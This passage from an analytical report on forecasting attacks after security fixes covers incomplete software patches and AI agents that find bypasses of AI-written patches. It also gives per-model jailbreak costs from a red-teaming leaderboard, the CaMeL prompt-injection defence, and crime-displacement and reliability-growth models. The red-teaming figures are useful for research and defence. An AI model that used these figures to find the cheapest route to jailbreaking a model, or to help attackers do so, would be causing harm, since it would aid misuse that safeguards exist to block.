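Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *x.js*, tested patches by running attacks against them. They gathered 1,616 advisories for packages written for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, and built a working attack for each flaw. For 947 of the advisories, they also had a patched version of the package. The attack failed on 812 of those versions and still succeeded on 94, or 10% of the versions they could test. The other 41 could not be installed or were no longer available.

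Some of the 94 have explanations other than a failed fix. For instance, an advisory may name the wrong version as patched when the fix came a release later. Afonso and colleagues therefore tried the same demonstrations on the latest release of each package, and only two packages were still exploitable. Both were popular, with more than 980,000 and 500,000 downloads a week, and every advisory listed their latest release as safe. However, a patch counted as a success if it stopped one demonstration, so the 812 successes may include many example-level fixes.

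In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh and colleagues studied 101 known flaws in programs written in Java, C and C++. For each flaw, they wrote exploits by hand and ran them against the program before and after its developers' official fix. For 40 of the flaws, at least one exploit worked on both versions. They call these candidate gaps because a real attacker may not be able to reach the path that survives the fix. They then used each project's history to determine the status of 23 gaps that clearly fell within the original flaw. Developers had later closed 14 of them, after a median of just over two years, and 9 were still open in August 2026.

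The share of official fixes with a gap is therefore between about 14%, counting only gaps that developers later closed, and 40%. The selection of flaws could bias either figure, because the set included only flaws for which the official fix stopped at least one exploit. This excluded fixes that did nothing.

The study's headline figure of 41% is the share of runs in which an AI agent bypassed a patch written by another AI agent. The first agent built an exploit from a description of the flaw, and the second patched the program until that exploit failed. The first agent then attacked the patched program for up to four rounds, looking for a different exploit of the same flaw. It succeeded in 41 of 101 runs and found 68 bypasses in all. Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. With three models from other developers, the share of successful runs ranged from 31% to 47%. The researchers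 call 41% an upper limit on the rate of distinct bypasses because their system checked that each new exploit worked, but not that it differed in substance from the last.

The agent was not noticeably less likely to find a bypass after earlier ones had been blocked. It found one in 41% of first rounds, 37% of second rounds, 53% of third rounds and 50% of fourth rounds, although only 15 runs reached the third round and 8 the fourth. The repairs may still have helped. Only programs with a successful bypass went on to the next round, so the later rounds contained the programs that were hardest to fix.

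The repeated attacks improved coverage somewhat. Patches from the full process blocked on average 84.7% of the handwritten exploits that the official fix blocked, compared with 78.1% for patches written in a single pass. The full-process patches also blocked more of the exploits that the official fix missed, 62.5% compared with 42.1%.

| Study | What it examined | What counted as a failure | Share |
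|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 25,113 patched flaws | Records show that the first fix was incomplete | 2.6% |
| Li and Paxson | Security fixes in open-source projects | The fix did not completely remedy the flaw | 7% |
| Afonso and colleagues | 906 patched versions | The original demonstration still works | 10% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | 101 official fixes | A handwritten exploit still works | 40% |
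| Iranmanesh and colleagues | 101 runs with AI-written patches | An AI agent finds another exploit | 41% |

Much of the spread comes from how hard the researchers looked. Reading records gives a rate of a few percent, while attacking each patch gives about 40%. The bottom two rows are the better guide to whether a determined attacker could find a variant, and the top two are the better guide to whether anyone will report a bypass of an ordinary patch.

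### Why fixes miss variants

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, studied 26 failed fixes in the Linux kernel. They found them by searching 17 databases for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect", so their sample can't be used to estimate how often fixes fail, but it does help explain why they fail. Some developers had treated the symptom of a crash without finding its cause. Others understood the flaw but overlooked similar code elsewhere, such as a second file system that needed the same change. A third group made a mistake in the fix itself. Eleven fixes left part of the original problem in place, and the other 15 were wrong or introduced a new flaw. The second fix usually came 50 to 200 days after the first, although in one case it took more than four years.

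Overlooked copies are the easiest of these to look for. Liu and colleagues compared the patterns of past fixes across 1,615 kernel flaws and found two incomplete fixes that nobody had reported. So if developers state in a notice that they searched for the same mistake elsewhere, that is a reason to expect the fix to cover more of the attack class.

AI-written patches may block only the demonstrated attack. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* describes an August 2026 test on six recent flaws that needed complicated fixes. According to noze's *Model-generated patches*, ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 6,080 patches, of which 46% fixed the flaw, but more than a third of those blocked the demonstration rather than the root cause. So at most about 31% of all the patches addressed the cause. The rate is probably higher for routine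 flaws, because the researchers picked difficult ones.

### ToolShell

Attackers who already want a target can quickly find a gap in a fix. In May 2025, a researcher demonstrated an attack, later called ToolShell, on Microsoft's SharePoint server software at a hacking contest in Berlin. It combined two flaws, one that let an attacker skip the login and another that let them run their own code on the server. According to Netlas, Microsoft patched both flaws on July 8, and by July 18 attackers were using variants that got around both patches by reaching the same faulty logic through other paths. Over the next two days, Microsoft gave the variants their own catalogue entries, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added one of them to its list of flaws under active attack.

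The ten days between patch and bypass may understate how long attackers would need if they started from nothing. Microsoft dated the first attempts to exploit the original flaws to July 7, the day before the patch, so at least some attackers already had a working method and only needed to adapt it.

Microsoft's second round of patches gave stronger protection, but even a patch with full coverage doesn't remove access that attackers already have. Attackers had stolen cryptographic keys from some servers, which would let them back in after the update, so Microsoft and CISA told customers to replace the keys as well.

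SAP, a maker of business software, had a similar failure that spring. According to Netlas, its emergency patch of April 24 for a flaw under active attack added a missing permission check but did not fix the unsafe code behind it. SAP fixed that code on May 13. Until then, the patch stopped all attackers except those who could pass the new check.

### A fix that removed most of a class

Android is the best-documented example of a class-level fix. Memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, have long been the largest source of serious flaws in C and C++ code. Languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent nearly all of them. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects code that it can't verify is memory-safe, except in sections that the programmer has marked as unsafe.

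Around 2019, Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. This still reduced memory-safety flaws because they are concentrated in recent code, while those in older code are gradually found and fixed. By Google's figures, memory-safety errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The yearly number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the drop in share was not just the result of other flaws becoming more common. In late 2025, Google reported one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, which it caught before release. It estimated about 1,000 such flaws per million lines of C and C++.

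Even this fix is partial for Android as a whole. It took years, the old C and C++ code is still there, and the language doesn't prevent logic errors such as a missing permission check. But a forecaster can lower the probability of an attack far more after this fix than after a patch, because it can block variants nobody anticipated.

### Why jailbreaks rarely allow a class-level fix

The Android fix works because "this program never touches memory it shouldn't" is a precise statement that a compiler can check for every possible input. AI developers have no equivalent for jailbreaks. Nobody can define exactly which answers are harmful, since the same paragraph of chemistry may help a student or a poisoner. Refusing is also a tendency the model learned from training examples, and no particular line of code produces it. Developers can train the model on the reported jailbreak and a thousand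 paraphrases, and it will probably refuse many related prompts as well, but they cannot check all the remaining prompts.

Most jailbreak fixes block either specific examples or a family of related attacks. Classifiers that examine the model's answers can cover a large family, because an attacker who disguises the question still needs a usable answer. They don't cover attacks that also disguise the answer or split it into parts that each look harmless.

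Fixes come closest to covering a whole attack class when they don't rely on the model's judgement. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, no prompt can make the model recall it, although an attacker may be able to supply the material or the model may work it out. Restricting a dangerous capability to verified users blocks everyone else however they word their prompts, as long as attackers can't get a verified account. Both measures also limit what legitimate users can do with the model.

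Broad fixes are more promising for prompt injection, because the developer can state a rule that software can enforce: text from an outside document must not decide what the agent does. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, applies this rule. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails or web pages but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a security policy. An instruction hidden in an email can still make the second model return false information, but it can't add a step to the program.

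CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee also covers only actions that the policies block. If a policy lets the agent send a file to any address that appears in an email, an attacker can still supply the address.

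## Attackers who switch to the routes left open

The coverage formula in the last section assumes that attackers give up when a fix closes their route. Some will instead switch to another route, which criminologists call displacement, and each success there cancels part of the fix's benefit. How much displacement to expect depends mostly on how much effort or money the remaining routes require and how well they work.

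### The cheapest route an attacker knows

In a simple model, attackers have different budgets and each takes the cheapest route they know. In this invented example, 100 attackers know two routes, one costing $100 and the other $300. Forty can spend at least $100 but less than $300, and the other 60 can spend $300 or more. All 100 use the $100 route. If a fix closes it, 60 move to the $300 route and 40 drop out. The fix stops 40% of the attackers, although all of them had been using the route it closed.

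If the attackers also knew a $50 route, they would all be using it already, so closing the $100 route would stop nobody.

If *N*(*x*) is the number of attackers who can spend at least *x*, then closing the cheapest route, at price *c*₁, when the next one costs *c*₂ stops

*N*(*c*₁) − *N*(*c*₂)

attackers. The forecaster therefore needs the price of the next route and some idea of how many attackers have budgets between the two prices. Developers' notices about a fix rarely give either.

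The model also covers fixes that make a route harder without closing it. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, the fix raised the average number needed from 10 to 100. At $10 an attempt, that raises the route's price from $100 to $1,000. But attackers with a $300 alternative will switch to it, so the price they face has only tripled. Making the first route even harder would not stop any more of them.

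The dollar amounts here include time, skill and the risk of getting caught. Attackers can also only switch to a route they know about. If only half of the 60 richer attackers know about the $300 route, the fix stops 70 attackers instead of 40, at least until the other 30 hear of it.

### The displacement formula

Forecasters seldom know attackers' budgets, but they can put the same idea into three numbers. Let *s* be the share of successful attacks that use the blocked route, *d* the share of those attackers who switch to another route, and *r* their success on the new route relative to the old one. The new attack rate is

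λ′ = λ[(1 − *s*) + *s* · *d* · *r*]

The first term covers attacks that already used other routes, and the second covers displaced attacks. In the $100 and $300 example, *s* is 1, *d* is 0.6 and *r* is 1, so the rate falls by 40%.

Suppose instead that the blocked route accounts for 80% of successful attacks, half of the attackers who used it switch to other routes, and those who switch succeed half as often as before. The rate of successful attacks then falls by 60% instead of 80%. If the probability of an attack was 50% before the fix, the rate-to-probability formula gives 24% afterward, compared with 13% if nobody switches. The values of *d* and *r* affect the result only through their product, which is 0.25 here.

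| *d* · *r* | Fall in attack rate | Probability after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody switches) | 80% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 43% |
| 1 (full displacement) | None | 50% |

The product can exceed 1 if the new route works better than the old one, which is possible when attackers had chosen the old route because it was easy. The fix would then raise the attack rate.

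The formula assumes that the fix blocks the route completely. If it covers only a share *c*, the cut in the attack rate becomes

*e* = *s* · *c* · (1 − *d* · *r*)

The family-level fix in the last section had *s* = 60% and *c* = 70%, which lowered a 50% forecast to 33%. With *d* · *r* at 0.25, the forecast falls only to 38%.

### Estimating the three inputs

A developer can estimate *s* from the successful misuse it detected before the fix, and an outsider can use incident reports. Both sources probably overstate the share of a well-known route, because defenders know what to look for.

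To estimate *d*, a developer can check how many blocked users return with a different technique or a new account. Outsiders can compare the price of the next route with what the likely attackers can spend. In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented them from committing a burglary. Their answers are weak evidence of what they would do, but they suggest that *d* need not be close to 1 even among experienced criminals.

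To estimate *r*, testers need to try the same tasks on the old route and the next best one, with as many attempts as a real attacker would make. If the old route works in 10% of attempts and the next best one in 1%, *r* is 0.1 for someone who tries once. For someone who makes 100 independent attempts, *r* is about 0.63 by the retry formula.

A developer can sometimes measure the product *d* · *r* directly. Suppose a developer counts 100 successful attacks on one route and 40 on all others in the six months before a fix, then none and 65 in the six months after it. Attacks on a similar service that received no fix grew by 10%, so without the fix the developer would have expected 110 attacks on the blocked route and 44 on the others. The fix prevented 110 attacks and 21 extra ones appeared elsewhere, so *d* · *r* is 21/110, or 0.19. Criminologists use the same design, with a treated area, the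 streets around it and a comparison area further away. In both settings, the estimate misses any attackers who moved somewhere nobody is counting.

### The price of jailbreaking four models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published price estimates for four competing models in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 jailbreaks for *AI Security Leaderboard* by combining 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced specialist chose the other 500.

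They tried each jailbreak on eight harmful requests in each of five domains. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the specialist | Average cost of finding one at random |
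|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is roughly what the random search cost divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the expected spending of someone who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first that works. Their formula is approximately

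cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and tests the promising ones on more, for a total of 103 each. In an invented example, an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first screen, one in 50 proves universal, and near-duplicates add 20% to the total cost. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate and expects to spend about $53 to find a universal one.

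| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they are 95% confident that an attacker using this method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists at all. This lower bound is the same in all twelve cells, including the two for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't show which of them is safest.

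The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Without the eight-request screen, for example, the cost of attacking Grok rises to between $719 and $954 in the four domains where it failed. The models' ranking is more reliable, since it stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

Other limitations suggest the true costs could be lower. The automated judge missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers identified. All the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker would learn from each refusal. Skill also made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the specialist's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. However, the true costs could also be higher, because nobody checked whether the answers were accurate enough to help with an attack.

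FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims too much for the $58 figure. It describes an attack that obtained harmful information "across every domain we tested". But the technical report counts a jailbreak even if it is universal in only one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

At these prices, the cheapest-route model implies that hardening Claude Fable 5 further would do little to stop an attacker who could get the same help from any of the four models. In the chemical domain, that attacker would start with Grok at $102. If SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, made it as resistant as Fable 5, the lowest price among the four would rise to Gemini's $307, and attackers with budgets between those prices would drop out. If Google fixed Gemini first, the lowest price would stay at $102.

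A fix can also protect one domain and leave others open in the same model. Using the specialist's combinations, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. After that update, a forecaster should lower the probability of biological misuse through Grok, but has no reason to lower the probability of cyberattacks.

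Prices also go out of date. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, a network-security company, rank the newer Grok 4.7 third for security, just above Claude Opus 5. F5 uses a different score, so the ranking doesn't give a new price for a universal jailbreak, but it is a reason not to assume that Grok is still the cheapest route.

### When another model can do the same job

All four models in FAR.AI's comparison are closed, meaning people can use them only through a service the developer controls. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, may take less effort to misuse than any of them. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that refused every harmful request they put to it directly. A jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model then worked on 100% of the requests, with about 15 minutes of effort.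 Two other attacks worked 99.6% of the time. DeepSeek can block the jailbreak on its own service, but it can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

An attacker who needs only what DeepSeek-V4-Pro can do can use it almost for free, so a fix to a closed model barely affects them. The fix matters much more if the attacker needs something that only the closed model can do. In the formula, this difference is mostly in *r*. Suppose all the attacks used the leading model before the fix, and 80% of the attackers carry on by other means after it. Suppose also that an attacker's project has a 6% chance of success with a jailbroken leading model, 2% with a weaker model and 0.5% without AI. These figures are again invented.

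| What attackers switch to | Success per project | *r* | Fall in attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally capable model | 6% | 1 | 20% |
| A weaker model | 2% | 0.33 | 73% |
| No AI model | 0.5% | 0.08 | 93% |

The same fix to the same model can therefore prevent a fifth of the attacks or more than nine-tenths. To find out which, a forecaster needs to compare what the available models can do, and the developer's test results for the fix won't help with that comparison.

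A capability may not stay exclusive for the whole forecast period. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If an equally capable open model appears halfway through a one-year forecast, the fall in the table would be 73% for the first six months and 20% for the next six, an average of about 47%.

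Switching to another closed model is harder than just paying its listed price, because the attacker may need a new account and risks another ban with each failed attempt. FAR.AI describes a race in which attackers who keep trying models either find a weak one, settle for something less severe or get caught. The race favours the attacker as long as developers don't share information about the people they ban.

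A closed model's resistance to jailbreaks can also be temporary or incomplete. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that every leading model was still vulnerable, although the time needed to jailbreak some had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. It also found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A person who would have spent 10 minutes may not spend 7 hours, but someone planning a serious attack over several weeks probably would.

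### Where attackers moved

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from airport security. American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, and the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Walter Enders later found that other complicated attacks, such as kidnappings, had replaced the hijackings one for one. One-for-one replacement means that *d* · *r* = 1 in the formula.

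Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a statistical model that tracks several kinds of attack at once to estimate how a policy aimed at one changes the others. After metal detectors were introduced, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. The fall in diplomatic incidents means that stopping one kind of attack can also reduce another.

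Metal detectors therefore justified a large cut in the forecast for hijackings, but perhaps none in the forecast for hostage-taking in general. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had earlier rated metal detectors the most successful of four policies against terrorism. That rating is compatible with heavy displacement if success means fewer attacks of the kind the policy targets. Counting incidents also gives the kidnapping of one person the same weight as the hijacking of a full aircraft, so metal detectors could still have saved many people from harm even if a kidnapping replaced every hijacking they prevented.

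Few other studies can confirm the size of the effect. Chicago Policy Review's *The Billion Dollar Question* (2016) describes a review that found only seven studies good enough to use among more than 20,000 documents on counter-terrorism. That review, too, found fewer hijackings and more attacks of other kinds. Public Safety Canada, a government department, warns that the field has almost no high-quality evaluations.

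Payment card fraud is a closer parallel to computer attacks, because fraudsters can switch from shops to websites without travelling. British banks replaced signatures and magnetic stripes with chips and PINs between 2003 and 2006. By the industry's figures, fraud on remote purchases, where the seller never sees the card, rose from £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008, while total card fraud rose from £505 million to £610 million. Criminals also copied the magnetic stripes that British cards still carried and used the copies in countries without chip readers.

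The United States made the change about ten years later. According to Federal Reserve figures, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. The rise was about one and a half times the fall. Online shopping was growing quickly and would have brought more fraud anyway, so these figures don't justify setting *d* · *r* at 1.5, but they are hard to reconcile with a value near zero.

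The British totals also show that displacement can be temporary. Card fraud had fallen to £341 million by 2011, after banks added checks to online purchases and more countries adopted chips. Closing the first route had made those fixes more valuable, because more of the remaining fraud used the routes they covered.

### Where most attackers gave up

The evidence from ordinary crime is different. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder, for example by adding locks, lighting or identity checks. Many evaluations tested for displacement in several ways, so the review has more than 570 observations. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* groups these observations by what offenders might have changed.

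| What offenders might change | Times examined | Signs of displacement | Signs that the benefit spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The last column records what criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Crime sometimes declines in places or against targets that received no extra protection, because offenders overestimate how far the new measures reach or decide that crime is no longer worth the effort. Multiplying the first term by (1 − *b*) adds this effect to the formula, where *b* is the share of attacks on other routes that the fix also prevents. In the example with *s* = 0.8 and *d* · *r* = 0.25, a *b* of 0.25 would lower the forecast only from 24% to 22%, because few attacks used the other routes before the fix.

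The 26% is the share of examinations that found any sign of displacement. It is not an estimate of *d*, because an examination counts equally whether 2% or 90% of the offences moved. Thirteen of the studies are a better guide to size, because they had enough data to compare spatial displacement with the crime prevented. When offenders did move, they cancelled only part of the gain on average.

The percentages are rough for other reasons too. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, which is a low standard. On the other hand, most studies looked only at nearby places, and they would have missed offenders who moved to another city or switched to a crime that victims seldom report. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* partly addresses the geographic problem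 by reviewing 43 studies of larger areas, where displacement was also uncommon.

The row for changes of method is the most relevant to jailbreaks and exploits, but it is based on only 49 examinations. One of the closest individual cases is cheque fraud in Sweden, which new identification procedures greatly reduced. Researchers checked a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have turned to and found no sign of displacement.

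Microsoft added protections to Windows that make many flaws harder to exploit without removing the flaws. Some of the earliest protections were against errors in the stack, a region of memory where programs keep short-lived data. In a 2013 study, Microsoft reported that stack errors had fallen from 43% of the exploited flaws in its software in 2006 to 7% in 2012. Attackers had switched to errors in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, which had become the type they exploited most.

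These shares can't show how many attackers switched, because every other type's share would also have risen if attackers had just stopped exploiting stack errors. New flaws kept appearing, though. Memory-safety errors still made up about 70% of those that Microsoft gave a catalogue number, according to its *What if we could eliminate an entire class of vulnerabilities* (2019).

The protections did make exploits harder to build. *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) describes a change from easy attacks on the stack to chains of several exploits that take more work. In a talk the same year, Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, said that widespread attacks had become the exception (PortSwigger, *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*). According to Miller (2020), when attackers did exploit a flaw, they most likely used it first in a targeted attack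 before a patch existed.

This is roughly what the cheapest-route model predicts. As the price rose, attackers with small budgets dropped out and those with large ones paid for a more complicated route. But Microsoft's data cover only exploits of its own software. A criminal who switched from exploits to stealing passwords would appear to have given up, even though the harm to victims might be much the same.

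### What decides how much displacement to expect

The strongest case for near-total displacement is that many computer attackers want a particular result and don't care how they get it. A burglar has to learn a new neighbourhood, but someone refused by one AI model can paste the same request into another within a minute. Attackers also share working methods, so knowledge of how to switch spreads quickly. When one model costs $58 to jailbreak and another costs at least $14,200, a determined attacker has little reason to stay with the hardened one.

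Displacement may be limited because many people who misuse a system are opportunists, who use a jailbreak because someone posted it and lose interest when it stops working. Others would switch but lack the money or skill for the next route, as seems to have happened with Windows exploits. The evidence on crime, which is much broader than the evidence on terrorism, has also repeatedly contradicted the assumption that offenders simply move elsewhere.

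These findings are compatible because they concern different attackers with different alternatives. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists motivation, familiarity with other targets and methods, and the availability of other opportunities as the main influences on displacement. Career criminals and people who commit crimes for money are more likely to switch than casual offenders. For a jailbreak, the forecaster should find out whether another available model can do the same task, how much effort or money it would take to jailbreak, and whether the likely attackers know how. If a capable open-weight model exists and the attackers are determined, the evidence from airports and payment cards is the better guide. For casual misuse of a capability that only one model has, the average results for ordinary crime are a better starting point, though even these may overstate displacement.

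Most forecasts involve a mix of attackers. Suppose a blocked route accounts for 80% of successful attacks, and that casual and determined attackers each carry out half of those. If *d* · *r* is 0.1 for casual attackers and 0.9 for determined ones (invented figures), the average is 0.5, and a 50% forecast falls to 34%. Now suppose the forecast covers only serious attacks, which only determined attackers carry out, and that the blocked route again accounts for 80% of them. The rate of serious attacks falls by only 8%, and a 50% forecast should fall to 47%.

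## What finding one flaw says about the flaws not yet found

After a fix closes one route, an attacker's chances of finding another in the same system depend on how many flaws remain. Nobody can count those flaws directly, but finding one flaw is evidence about the rest. In the earlier example of weak and sound systems, that evidence raised the probability of an attack slightly more than the fix lowered it, but the effect of the evidence can be much larger.

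### Few flaws or many

Suppose a forecaster thinks a new system is equally likely to have few flaws or many. Researchers have a 10% chance of finding a flaw in the first week if there are few and an 80% chance if there are many. The chance of a successful attack within a year is 10% with few flaws and 50% with many. Fixing the first flaw found lowers these chances of attack to 1% and 45%. The second stays high because attackers still have plenty of other flaws to use. These figures are invented.

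The forecast probability of an attack starts at 30%. If researchers find a flaw in the first week, a Bayes factor of 8 raises the probability of many flaws to 89%. Once the developer has fixed that flaw, the forecast is 0.89 × 45% + 0.11 × 1%, or about 40%.

| What the forecaster learns | Probability of many flaws | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 30% |
| Researchers found a flaw in the first week | 89% | 46% |
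| They found one and the developer fixed it | 89% | 40% |
| They found nothing in the first week | 18% | 17% |
| They found one, as was 80% likely either way, and the developer fixed it | 50% | 23% |

The fix did help, since the forecast would have been 46% without it. With these attack probabilities, the forecast ends up above 30% only if a discovery is at least 1.9 times as likely with many flaws as with few. The forecast also falls if the fix is broad enough to bring the chance of an attack on a system with many flaws below 34%. A forecaster who was already 95% sure that there were many flaws would lower their forecast from 48% to 45%, because the discovery could make them only slightly more sure.

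An expected discovery should hardly change the forecaster's view of the system, as the last row shows. If researchers search for a year, and each week is independent, they have a 99.6% chance of finding at least one flaw even when there are few. Finding one then has a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, so only the fix affects the forecast. The number they found is still informative, because they would have found something in about 42 of the 52 weeks if there were many flaws, compared with about five if there were few.

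A forecaster who raises the forecast after a discovery should also lower it after a week without one. Otherwise the forecast will drift upwards for no good reason. The two revised forecasts, 46% after a discovery and 17% after a week without one, average to the original 30% when weighted by how likely each outcome was.

Finding a flaw often also changes how hard people search for others. After Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was discovered in 2014, the project's developers tripled the number of code changes they made each month. By the end of 2016, they and others had found and fixed 91 flaws. Reports rise in such cases partly because more people are looking.

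### Reliability growth models

Software engineers use the faults found so far to estimate how many remain. In the simplest reliability growth model, a program starts with *N* faults, each causing failures at the same rate φ, and developers remove each fault when it first appears. After *i* fixes the failure rate is (*N* − *i*)φ, so removing half the faults halves the rate.

Bev Littlewood's model of 1981 drops the assumption that all faults are alike. Their rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers, with shape α and a second parameter β in units of time. Frequent faults tend to appear early, so a fault that has stayed hidden for time *t* is probably a rare one. The failure rate is

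(*N* − *i*) × α/(β + *t*)

A program with 20 faults, α = 1 and β = 10 months (invented figures) starts with two failures a month. After ten months developers should have fixed about ten faults, and the failure rate from the remaining ten is 10 × 1/20, or 0.5 a month. Removing half the faults has cut the rate by 75%, because the faults that caused failures most often tended to appear first.

In both models, *N* is assumed to be known, so a fix always lowers the estimated rate. In the example with either few flaws or many, the forecast could rise only because the total was uncertain. The next table shows how uncertain the total must be for the forecast to rise. In each row, the forecaster initially expects 20 flaws, and a search has a 50% chance of finding each one.

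| Belief about the total before the search | Expected to remain if the search finds 5 | If it finds 10 | If it finds 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Moderately uncertain (Poisson distribution) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Very uncertain (standard deviation of about 15) | 5.8 | 10 | 14.2 |

In the middle row, the number of flaws left is independent of the number found. A forecaster who knew the total should expect fewer remaining flaws after more are found, while one who had little idea of the total should expect more. The bottom row applies to most people judging a new system from outside, because they have little idea of the total.

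Models of imperfect repair allow for fixes that fail. If a repair removes the fault with probability *p* and introduces a new one with probability *r*, the expected number of faults after *i* repairs is

*N* − (*p* − *r*)*i*

With 20 faults, ten perfect repairs leave ten. If *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.1, ten repairs leave 12. If *r* equals *p*, repairs make no progress. The formula assumes that *p* and *r* stay the same, although the last faults may well be harder to repair than the first.

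### A worst-case bound

A forecaster rarely has the data to estimate φ, or α and β. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* derives a limit that needs only the initial number of faults and the time in use.

A fault with failure rate λ has a probability of exp(−λ*t*) of remaining undiscovered after time *t*, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λexp(−λ*t*). Frequent faults contribute little because someone has almost certainly found them, and very rare ones contribute little because they hardly ever cause a failure. The largest possible contribution comes from a fault with λ = 1/*t*, and it equals 1/(*et*), where *e* is about 2.718. For *N* faults,

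expected failure rate ≤ *N*/(*et*)

A program released with 20 faults and used for 1,000 days should therefore have at most 0.0074 failures a day. The probability of at least one failure in the next 30 days is then at most 20%. Twice as much use would halve the bound on the rate. If developers have to see each fault *d* times before they can fix it, the bound on the rate becomes *Nd*/(*et*), and with *d* = 2 the bound on the 30-day probability rises to 36%.

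The bound assumes that removing one fault doesn't affect the others, that each fault causes failures at a constant rate because people keep using the program in the same way, and that developers fix a fault as soon as it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield checked the bound against an experiment with three versions of a program that had 31 distinct faults between them. Most of the observed times between failures were longer than the bound required. However, they used the known number of faults, which a forecaster would have to estimate. They expect the bound to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extends the method to programs that may have no faults.

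For attacks, the assumption about use is the weak point. A thousand days of ordinary use is little evidence of what someone could find by deliberately trying inputs that no customer would. Bishop and Bloomfield find that when a program's users move from one part of it to another, the operating time that counts as evidence effectively restarts from zero with each new part. An attacker who turns to a neglected feature has the same effect. Only time spent on hostile testing of the part under attack counts toward a security forecast.

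### The chance of meeting something new

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't need the number of faults at all. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from work on the German Enigma codes, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If *n* observations include *f*₁ species seen exactly once, the probability that the next observation is a new species is about

*f*₁/*n*

We can see why by removing one observation at random and treating it as the next to arrive. It would be new only if it were the only observation of its species, which is true of *f*₁ of the *n* observations.

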